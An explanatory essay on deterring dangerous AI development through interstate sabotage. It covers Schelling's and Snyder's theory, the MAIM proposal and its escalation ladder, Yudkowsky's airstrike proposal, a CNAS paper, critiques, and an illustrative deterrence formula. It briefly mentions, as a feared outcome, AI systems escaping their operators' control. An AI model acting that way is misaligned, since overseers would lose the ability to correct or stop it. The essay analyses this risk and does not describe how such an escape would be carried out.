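# Deterring dangerous AI development when few actors can carry it out

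## What deterrence is, and what it would have to stop

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by threatening to make the act fail or do the actor more harm than good. The practice is ancient, but most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists were working out how to keep the Soviet Union from attacking the United States or its allies in the nuclear age.

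Some strategists now want to apply deterrence theory to artificial intelligence. Under their proposals, a state that trained or ran a sufficiently dangerous AI system would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). To judge whether such a threat could work, readers need some Cold War vocabulary and a rough picture of how developers build AI systems, since the sabotage would have to interfere with that process.

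### Deterrence and compellence

Most later writing on threats relies on the distinction between deterrence and compellence that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling coined the term "compellence" for using threats to make an actor stop, undo or begin something.

In his everyday example, a driver who parks across the road deters the next driver, who can choose to stop or crash. If the second driver wants the parked car out of his way, he has to compel, which is harder. He must drive so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving the first driver just enough time to clear the road.

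The military cases follow the same pattern. The Western garrison in West Berlin deterred just by being there, and nobody could mistake what it would resist. American policy toward Cuba in 1962 also began as deterrence. The United States had warned against installing weapons on the island, but some part of the warning was unclear or unconvincing, and Soviet missiles arrived anyway. The Soviet government could then leave them in place, and President Kennedy had to make the next move. He chose a naval blockade, which could not remove the missiles but gave the Soviet government about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships would turn back or seek a collision.

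Compellence needs a deadline, because without one the target can always put off complying, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible. It also needs a more exact demand than deterrence does, because an order to go back, unlike an order to stop, must specify how far. Compliance is also humiliating, because the target can't easily deny that it gave in to a threat. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, but it could hardly claim that it had already been planning to withdraw its missiles from Cuba.

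Both kinds of threat depend on assurance, a credible promise that an actor who complies will not suffer for it. "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if he believes he won't be shot once he does. A deterrer makes this promise more credible with each day that he leaves a compliant opponent alone. Someone who demands that an opponent withdraw a mile has no such record, so the opponent may reasonably expect a demand for a second mile.

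Schelling also noticed that a threat to make someone stop what he is already doing falls between the two and is much like compellence, even when the person making the threat thinks of it as deterrence. Threatening an AI project that nobody has begun is deterrence in the strict sense, but threatening one that already has staff, money and machines brings in the deadlines, inexact demands and loss of face that come with compellence.

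### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder divided threats into denial, which would make the aggressor's act fail, and punishment, which would inflict harm beyond that failure. Good locks deter a burglar by denial. The prospect of prison deters him by punishment, since it doesn't physically keep him out of the house. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that societies mostly deter criminals by hurting them afterwards, rather than by putting electric fences and armed guards on every door.

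In Cold War Europe, NATO troops able to hold a line against Soviet tanks would have provided deterrence by denial, while American nuclear missiles aimed at the Soviet Union provided deterrence by punishment. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* describes the trade-off Snyder saw between them. Punishment threatens far more damage than denial, but a defender may well hesitate to inflict it because the other side can hit back just as hard. The defender is more likely to carry out denial, and the aggressor can estimate its effects more easily. Snyder conceded that the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

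He also defined deterrence broadly. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage in which he allowed for promised rewards as well as threats, and concluded that deterrence "does not have to depend on military force." Trade sanctions and computer sabotage therefore count as deterrence. Sabotage that hits only a rival's AI project is denial, but it becomes punishment once it spreads to other things the rival values. The difference will matter a good deal for the risk of war.

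### What a working threat requires

The deterrer must have the capability and the will to carry out its threat, and must communicate both. The target must weigh the threatened consequences when deciding what to do. Deterrence depends on credibility, which is the target's belief that the deterrer can and will act. Schelling borrowed an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which an anarchist chemist walks unmolested past the London police with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. The explosives give him the capability, but the police leave him alone because they believe he would use them.

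Deterrence requires a target that responds to the prospect of harm. Schelling remarked that a threat of damage is useless against an unmanned vehicle. A threat can also fail against a government if the leaders who decide have staked too much on a policy to give it up, and the people frightened by the threat have no say.

In a talk summarised in NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018), the political scientist Michael Mazarr, of the RAND Corporation, sorted twelve variables in deterrence into three groups: how motivated the aggressor is, how clear the defender has been, and whether the aggressor finds the threat credible and intimidating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, drew on Mazarr's work for a checklist aimed at AI. The checklist, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), has seven conditions, three of them about the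 red line, the activity that triggers a response. Nobody should be able to commit the unwanted act without crossing the line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and state it clearly. A border easily meets all three conditions as a red line against invasion, but a red line for AI development may not.

Alexander George, another American theorist of deterrence, reduced the aggressor's calculation to a formula, which Yamashita reproduces. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that

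p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost of the attack to the aggressor, R is the damage he expects to suffer, and B is the benefit he hopes to gain. Rearranged, the condition is that p must exceed B / (B + C + R). If the prize is worth as much as the combined losses, the threat has to be more likely than not. If the prize is worth nine times as much, the aggressor must put the chance of retaliation above 90 per cent.

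The formula assumes that an aggressor who meets retaliation gets no prize. That fits denial, but under pure punishment he keeps the prize and suffers the penalty. The condition then becomes p(C + R) > B, and a prize worth more than the penalty is worth taking even when punishment is certain. Some governments may come to see advanced AI as the key to lasting dominance, and a threat that cannot take that prize away is much less likely to deter them.

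### Mutual assured destruction, and striking first

Nuclear mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each of two enemies can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. It deters almost entirely through the threat of punishment. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964), there was no apparent way to prevent one nuclear power from devastating another's homeland if it really wished to, so each side relied on the certainty of retaliation. That certainty requires forces that would survive a first strike. If one side could destroy all of the other's missiles and bombers before they left the ground, it could attack without fear, and the weaker side would have reason to fire early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons. Nuclear powers therefore use submarines, hardened silos and mobile launchers, which an attacker could not hope to find and destroy all at once,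 so a government that is sure it can retaliate later has much less reason to fire early.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage of an AI project would come before any attack. Strategists distinguish two ways of acting first, pre-emptive and preventive. A pre-emptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. The textbook example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent the danger was. A preventive attack is made when no assault is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

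Sabotaging an AI project would nearly always be preventive. As precedents from the nuclear age, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, was preventive sabotage that did go ahead, but it was covert and limited. Schelling's point about assurance applies here, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has good reason to hurry.

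### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build AI systems at or near the most capable level. Its main physical input is compute, the chips and processing power needed to train and run a model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. These sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and fast connections between machines. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city.

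The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that start out roughly random. During the training run, the chips run the model on an enormous amount of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats for weeks or months, and engineers save copies along the way in case something breaks. Later, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the weights again based on scores or human feedback.

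Training produces a set of files, the model's weights, that fits on a few storage drives. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used for training, but running many thousands at once takes a large data centre, as training does.

Each part of this process gives a rival something to attack or something to watch.

| Part | Why a rival might target it | What it might reveal |
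|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few firms make the best ones, and replacing them takes time | Sales and shipments indicate who could train a large model |
| Data centre | It is big, expensive and cannot move | Satellites can see the construction and the cooling plant |
| Power supply | The chips stop without it | Grid connections and new generators hint at the scale of the project |
| Training run | Interference can waste weeks of work, though engineers can go back to a saved copy | Internal records and staff know what the developer is training |
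| Weights | A thief gets the finished model; erasing them helps only if no copy survives | Tests of the model show what it can do |

The parts of AI development that are easiest to see are the least useful for judging danger. From above, a data centre training a system that other states would fear looks much like one answering customers' questions. MIRI also points out that a model's abilities can grow after a training run ends, because later training and the software around the model can extend them in ways its developers do not fully foresee. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think that a regime of mutual sabotage stays stable only while states can see into one another's projects and interfere with them. They judge both conditions likely to hold while frontier training needs so many chips, but warn that this could change.

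### The two fears

The threats are meant mainly to deter the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and his two co-authors argue that a rival's attempt to build it endangers other states whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The co-authors are a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI.

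If the rival succeeds, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed states could not resist. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for a lesser case, in which nuclear deterrence stays intact but a new weapon lets its owner subdue opponents, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. In the more serious case, AI helps to locate submarines, track mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles left after a first strike. Mutual assured destruction depends on those surviving forces.

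The other fear is loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The harm would spread beyond the country that built the system, so a reckless project threatens even states that have no quarrel with its owner.

Both fears involve intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. AI that assists human researchers, however much, does not qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers, but the argument holds with a much smaller gain. A tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and a state moving at that pace might gain a permanent lead over its rivals.

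They also think that a recursion run at full speed would probably end in loss of control. Current safeguards are only partly reliable, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but they suggest that officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a risk above ten per cent.

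Some analysts dispute these premises. Some hold that AI favours defenders and that even its open release poses no real security threat, a view Hendrycks and colleagues describe and reject. Others doubt that progress would be so fast. Research requires experiments, experiments require chips, and factories can't be copied like software, so recursive improvement might level off early. Turning capable software into military dominance is a further step, since someone would still have to build hardware such as undersea sensors and deploy it. Even Barnett and Scher, who regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, list converting an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult challenges facing any state that tried.

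The disagreement about loss of control is mostly about its probability, which the evidence cannot settle. The claim that loss of control is "highly likely" rests on argument, because a direct test would be the event everyone wants to avoid. MIRI says any calculation of deterrence involves profound uncertainties, including the probability of loss of control and the level of capability that dominance would require.

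A government can act on either fear even if it is mistaken, but the two fears call for different assurances. A state that fears domination might accept a share in the benefits and some say over how its rival uses the system. Those promises would not reassure a state that fears the rival will lose control of the system, because it believes the rival could not keep them.

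## Proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage

### Force behind a moratorium

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME magazine that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. He feared loss of control over AI, whichever country caused it. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called on governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and to end all large training runs. They would cap the compute that anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. Governments and armed forces would not be exempt. States would also agree to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold.

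Yudkowsky's article proposed airstrikes as a last resort. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he argued, the signatories should be willing to destroy it, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

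Some readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, though he would make them even against a nuclear-armed state. He wanted the threat to be explicit because a misunderstanding could lead to war. For example, Russia might promise to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and so expect the allies to back down, while the allies thought the danger to humanity so great that they would strike anyway. A warning that Russia believed might prevent that war.

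He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten an outsider in this way. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, Iraq's unfinished nuclear reactor.

The scheme handles the problem of assurance well. A state that gives up large training runs knows that the signatories have given them up too, so it does not lose a race by complying. But the threat requires a coalition of powerful states that have already agreed to stop, and forming one is difficult. MIRI has since drafted an agreement for such a coalition, but no government has to join it.

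### Why MAIM might already exist

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted a form of deterrence that could start without a coalition. In March 2025 they argued that the leading AI powers can already sabotage one another's projects and have strong reasons to do so. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their strategy also calls for states to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

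Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains the reasoning with two countries, the United States as the leader and China as the rival. In this example, whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate everyone else, so China would rather risk war than let the United States get there alone. The United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. If both governments see matters this way, they settle for slower development and neither has to attack.

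In this scenario, the country that is behind in AI threatens the one that is ahead. Whether the threat works depends heavily on the leading country's preferences, because a country that values winning above peace has no reason to concede. Critics have strongly challenged the assumptions about those preferences.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals have the means to sabotage frontier AI projects because of how companies build their models. Building them requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to access their information. Powerful states could also delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort,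 and less careful competitors might overtake it.

The physical part of this argument is hard to dispute, because a large data center cannot be moved and a foreign government can find out where it is. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The site has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts.

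### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any act of sabotage against a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, a sequence that runs from mild to severe:

1. Espionage comes at the bottom. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got. This does no damage, but a government that skips it will not know what to attack or whether to attack at all.
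2. With covert sabotage, insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that training goes badly or the finished model disappoints. Stuxnet is the usual precedent.
3. An overt cyberattack gives up the secrecy. The attacker might disable the power or cooling on which a data centre depends, and the victim would know at once that something had gone wrong.
4. Kinetic attack means missiles or bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders would consider it if milder measures failed, but they think it would probably be unnecessary.
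5. At the top are wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things its rival values other than AI, or climbs the military ladders that already exist between nuclear powers.

The middle three rungs are forms of denial, meant to disable the AI project itself. The top rung is punishment, which threatens the country that owns the project. The order therefore reflects a change in purpose as well as an increase in damage.

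Covert sabotage may be the safest way to delay a project, but it is a poor deterrent if the project's engineers blame a failed training run on their own mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja want the intermediate steps to show a rival that other states are growing more alarmed and are prepared to go further. Overt attacks do this much better, but they are also much more likely to provoke retaliation.

Data centres have already come under kinetic attack during a war in the Gulf. According to Help Net Security, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American firms as possible targets. It then threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it.

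Iran's strikes on commercial facilities in neighbouring countries show that cheap drones can reach very expensive computers, and that a government at war will use them this way. The strikes are weaker evidence for MAIM as a whole, because the conflict had other causes and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A peacetime strike on the territory of a nuclear power would be a far larger step.

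### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is the default, but they do not expect it to last without effort. They propose that AI powers remain vulnerable to sabotage by one another. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

These proposals start with a clear escalation ladder. Each government should know roughly what its rivals will do, and in what order, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack on one data centre for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should tie their threats to concrete security interests and keep talking about where the red lines are.

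Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Remote siting would also make the threat of a strike more believable, because a leader who might hesitate to bomb a suburb could find it easier to order a strike on an isolated building in a desert. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the threat works, because if it fails to deter, remote siting will have made the attack easier to order.

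The most contentious measure is a ban on hardening AI projects, meaning protecting them so well that sabotage would no longer work. A government that started building an enormous data centre underground would seem to be preparing to race without fear of interference, and its rivals might attack before it was finished. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's post, suggested that states could enforce the ban themselves by threatening to sabotage any such project during construction.

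*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. It proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Both proposals draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and both can find support there, because each superpower protected its retaliatory forces and left its cities exposed. MAIM treats data centres like cities, which must remain exposed so that their owners show restraint. A resilience strategy treats them more like missile submarines, which are stabilising because nobody gains by attacking them first. However, a protected AI project might go on to overturn the balance of power, which a surviving submarine fleet only preserves. The case for leaving data centres exposed is therefore strongest if superintelligence would bring dominance, and gets weaker as that becomes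 less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections. Data centres look much alike from outside, so a state relying on spies alone might attack the wrong one. It can use the threat of sabotage as leverage when asking for access. AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site was keeping to the rules, without revealing its owner's secrets. Joint off-switches would let more than one state halt a project without attacking it.

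Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope that deterrence will hold off a destabilising project for some years while states build something better. They argue that governments will not accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage might supply one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to reach a compatible result. When his model includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or misaligned AI, the players cooperate on nonproliferation under some conditions. The path Hendrycks and Khoja hope for is therefore possible in principle, but the model gives little evidence about whether actual governments would take it.

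### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting that states will behave this way or urging them to. Delaney's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats MAIM as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and forcibly stop rivals from racing. The defender in the comments agreed that the original paper could have been clearer, and separated the prediction from the recommendation.

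The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple any AI project that depends on a vast concentration of chips, and will have a motive to do so if a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable in this way, even if new methods let developers train powerful models with fewer chips or in better-protected places.

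These claims need different evidence. Someone could accept that states are likely to sabotage one another and still think it a dreadful basis for policy, or like the policy but doubt that any government would carry out the threat. The recommendations also count somewhat against the strongest form of the forecast, because nobody would need to promise not to harden a data centre if mutual vulnerability were unavoidable.

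Wildeford and Delaney mostly dispute MAIM's forecast. Governments now regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM requires that attitude to change. Leaders would also have to be very confident that a rival was close to dominance before they risked a war over it. China or the United States might fail to notice in time that the other was close.

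Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little persuading to spy on a rival's technology or prepare ways to disrupt it, because that is already their job. They add that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The point about agencies is persuasive for milder measures, but much less so for more severe ones, where a head of government has to approve an attack and deal with the consequences.

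A separate objection to the recommendation, from Wildeford and Delaney, is that an American government that accepted MAIM would help freeze the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. It could instead threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its projects and hide their progress. They call this risky but are not sure it is riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings about red lines and escalation.

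### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and check whether each is present in the AI case. They judge four to be missing and three doubtful.

A nuclear attack clearly crosses a red line, but progress towards superintelligence comes in steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Early-warning systems can detect incoming missiles, whereas a developer might hide an AI project, or run it openly without outsiders understanding what the model can do. A country under nuclear attack knows who fired, but Wildeford and Delaney think an AI-enabled attack could imitate another country's methods or come from autonomous systems with no clear operator. Nuclear powers all understand the logic of retaliation, while governments have not yet adopted the logic of MAIM.

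Deterrence between AI powers may lack some features of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can be fairly sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back, and that they would do terrible damage. Nobody knows whether a country could still respond after an advanced AI attack, or how much sabotaging an AI project would achieve, since the victim might rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere. An advanced AI system might also escape its operators' control, whereas a warhead sits inert until someone launches it.

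Hendrycks and Khoja think this list is based on the wrong standard for MAIM. MAD rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on pre-emption. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, even if the rival has not attacked anyone. The victim does not need to know who did the damage, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back either way. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAD survived even though several of its assumptions did not fully hold in practice.

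The reply answers some of the points on the list. MAIM does not require a retaliatory force that survives a first strike. The point about attribution also partly fails, because Wildeford and Delaney have in mind attacks carried out by AI, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. The danger that AI will escape control gives rivals another reason to stop a reckless project, so it does little to show that they would leave it alone.

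But pre-emption makes other items on the list more important. Unlike a government that waits to retaliate, one that acts first has to decide before an attack has removed its doubts. It has to rely on evidence of what a model may become, and it has to believe that sabotage will work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that some ambiguity about the line can be useful. Critics dispute all of this, and the reply largely leaves open whether sabotage is reliable.

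The victim of sabotage may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed this threat, it might refrain from the sabotage that was supposed to deter the United States.

The case for sabotage also depends partly on calling it "pre-emption", which means striking first against an imminent attack. Most sabotage of AI projects would be preventive, since no attack would be imminent, and Hendrycks and colleagues used the word "preventive" in the original paper. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the term "pre-emption" by arguing that a rival with sole control of superintelligence would threaten other states' existence, so trying to build it could count as an act of war. When Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive,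 Hendrycks and Khoja answered that those words better describe the bid for dominance. A government that doubts superintelligence would bring such power has little reason to accept this, and would probably see the sabotage as the first act of aggression.

As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it failed to deter a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on defences that it could otherwise spend on research. It might choose safer methods to avoid sabotage, and if it refused every request for transparency, others would learn something about its intentions. These would be real benefits, but slowing the state down would achieve less than deterring it.

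### The proposal to prepare for strikes on China

In early September 2026, several outlets reported that a former Obama administration official wanted the United States to prepare for military strikes on Chinese data centres. The reports were based on *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security staffer who now works on Asian security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published the paper on 27 August. *Superpowers and AGI* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

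Of Stokes's nine recommendations, the one relevant to sabotage is that the government hold an exercise in which officials work out when and how they might act against a Chinese attempt to build AGI, but he does not recommend ordering any bombing. His other recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds AGI first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, whose leader had discussed the subject with President Trump in Beijing in May.

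Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage from the body of the report on how a "laggard state" could intervene, including by sabotaging the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling kinetic attack "the final option" and the most dangerous one. According to press accounts, he wants the government to consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has one, while weighing the risk of a general war. At an event after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions.

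Some of the coverage made Stokes sound more certain than he is. TechRadar wrote that he thinks the United States "should" try sabotage, while Wilkins introduced the same words with "could". Wilkins also writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and declines to judge whether it will come. He also doubts that a country with AGI would automatically dominate its rivals, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. That doubt weakens the case for his most extreme option, preventive war, which is harder to justify if a rival's AGI might not change the balance of power very much.

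A private exercise prepares an option without threatening to use it, so it would deter nobody until the other side heard of it. In this case, the other side heard immediately. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas could pass from think tanks into American policy. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres for what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

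A newspaper commentary shows how the proposal looks to those it targets, though it is not a statement of what China would do. This is also where Stokes's version differs most from the others. Signatories to Yudkowsky's proposed agreement would stop their own large training runs, and MAIM would leave American projects as exposed to sabotage as Chinese ones. None of Stokes's nine recommendations would limit American work on AGI, so a Chinese government that complied would have no assurance that the United States would not build AGI and use it against China.

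| Version | Who threatens whom | Trigger | Response | Intended end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Signatories threaten any state outside the agreement | Building a large GPU cluster | Conventional airstrike | A worldwide halt to large training runs |
| MAIM as a forecast | Any capable state threatens a rival that pulls ahead | A bid for AI dominance, such as an intelligence recursion | Sabotage, from covert interference to missiles | A standoff without a treaty |
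| MAIM as a policy | The same states, each leaving its own projects exposed | The same, with lines that governments clarify in talks | A ladder that all sides understand | Verified limits on dangerous projects |
| Stokes's proposal for CNAS | The United States would prepare to act against China | China reaching AGI or coming close | Options from cyberattack to air or missile strikes | China does not gain AGI first |

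## When the threat of sabotage outweighs the gain from racing

Under any of these proposals, a government that wants to race has to judge whether racing is still worthwhile when rivals might attack its project. George's formula has a single probability of retaliation, but this case needs separate terms for the chances that rivals overlook the project, notice it but hesitate, or attack it and fail.

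### The calculation

Suppose at first that nobody will interfere. The government values winning at V and estimates that its project will succeed with probability p, so the expected value of racing is pV − C, where C is the project's cost. Holding back is worth S, which includes the ordinary uses of AI that no rival objects to and any safety the government gains if its rivals also hold back. The government races if pV − C is greater than S.

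Now add a rival that threatens sabotage. The sabotage stops the project only if the rival detects it in time (probability d), decides to act (probability s), and attacks effectively (probability k). All three must happen, so the chance of losing the project to sabotage is dsk, and the expected prize shrinks to p(1 − dsk)V. That is the effect of denial. The rival may also inflict a punishment L, such as sanctions or attacks on other things the government values. The government suffers L whenever the rival acts, even if the project survives, so the expected punishment is dsL. The threat deters when

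p(1 − dsk)V − dsL − C < S

The table works through two cases. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Term | Weak threat | Strong threat |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning, V | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success without sabotage, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the project, C | 10 | 10 |
| Value of restraint, S | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of detection, d | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the rival acts, s | 0.5 | 0.9 |
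| Chance that the attack works, k | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that sabotage stops the project, dsk | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Value of racing if L = 0 | 32.5 | 3.6 |
| Punishment needed to deter | More than about 42 | None |

Without any threat, racing would be worth 40 in both cases, double the value of restraint. Under the weak threat, the rival will probably find the project and has an even chance of acting if it does, but the combined chance of stopping the project is only 15 per cent. Racing is therefore still worth 32.5, which is 12.5 more than restraint. Because the rival would act only 30 per cent of the time, it would have to threaten a punishment of about 42 to close that gap. Under the strong threat, denial is enough to deter racing without any added punishment.

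Denial alone is enough when dsk exceeds 1 − (S + C)/pV, which is 40 per cent with these numbers. If d, s and k are equal, each must be about 74 per cent. A government that thinks there is only a one-in-three chance its rival is willing to attack will race, however good the rival's spies and hackers are, unless the rival also threatens punishment.

The size of the prize, V, matters even more. If V is 1,000, the strong threat works only if the punishment is at least about 130. A government is therefore harder to deter if it expects winning to bring the lasting dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though rivals who share that expectation have more reason to attack.

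The probabilities in the formula are the racing government's own estimates, so even an excellent rival intelligence service won't deter a government that thinks its project is secret. Analysts also disagree about the true values. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes how well states can watch one another, which affects d. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would lower k.

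The chance that the rival attacks depends on whether it expects to prevent more harm to itself than the attack would bring. Suppose it would suffer a harm H if the project succeeded and a harm R if it attacked, mostly through retaliation. An attack averts an expected harm of pkH, so it makes sense only if pkH is greater than R. If p and k are both 0.5, H has to be more than four times R. Unreliable sabotage therefore weakens the threat in two ways, because it is less likely to stop the project and the rival is less likely to try it.

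MAIM has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, if the racing government's condition and the saboteur's both hold. They may well not, but *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, goes too far in rejecting MAIM on the ground that it never settles into an equilibrium.

### Abecassis's seven conditions

David Abecassis wrote MIRI's checklist for deterrence before he had such a formula in mind, but most of its conditions correspond to terms in the formula.

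| Condition | What it affects | Abecassis's view of MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | d | Doubtful, because developers can advance in small steps |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | d | Doubtful, because outsiders struggle to judge a model's abilities |
| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | The target's estimates of d and s | Hendrycks and colleagues leave the line imprecise |
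| The deterrer's capability is credible | k | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The deterrer's will is credible | s | Uncertain for overt attacks, though gradual escalation might help |
| The threat outweighs the potential net gain | The whole inequality | Delay seems too small a cost to set against dominance |
| The target responds sufficiently to costs and benefits | Whether the inequality applies at all | Caution may help, but fear and domestic politics may not |

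Abecassis considers the red lines MAIM's main problem, but his doubts about delay matter just as much to the calculation. If sabotage only slows a project, a determined state may accept the delay and carry on. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides kept developing AI at a slower pace. He had not yet seen even unrestricted sabotage stop development, though he admits the sample is small.

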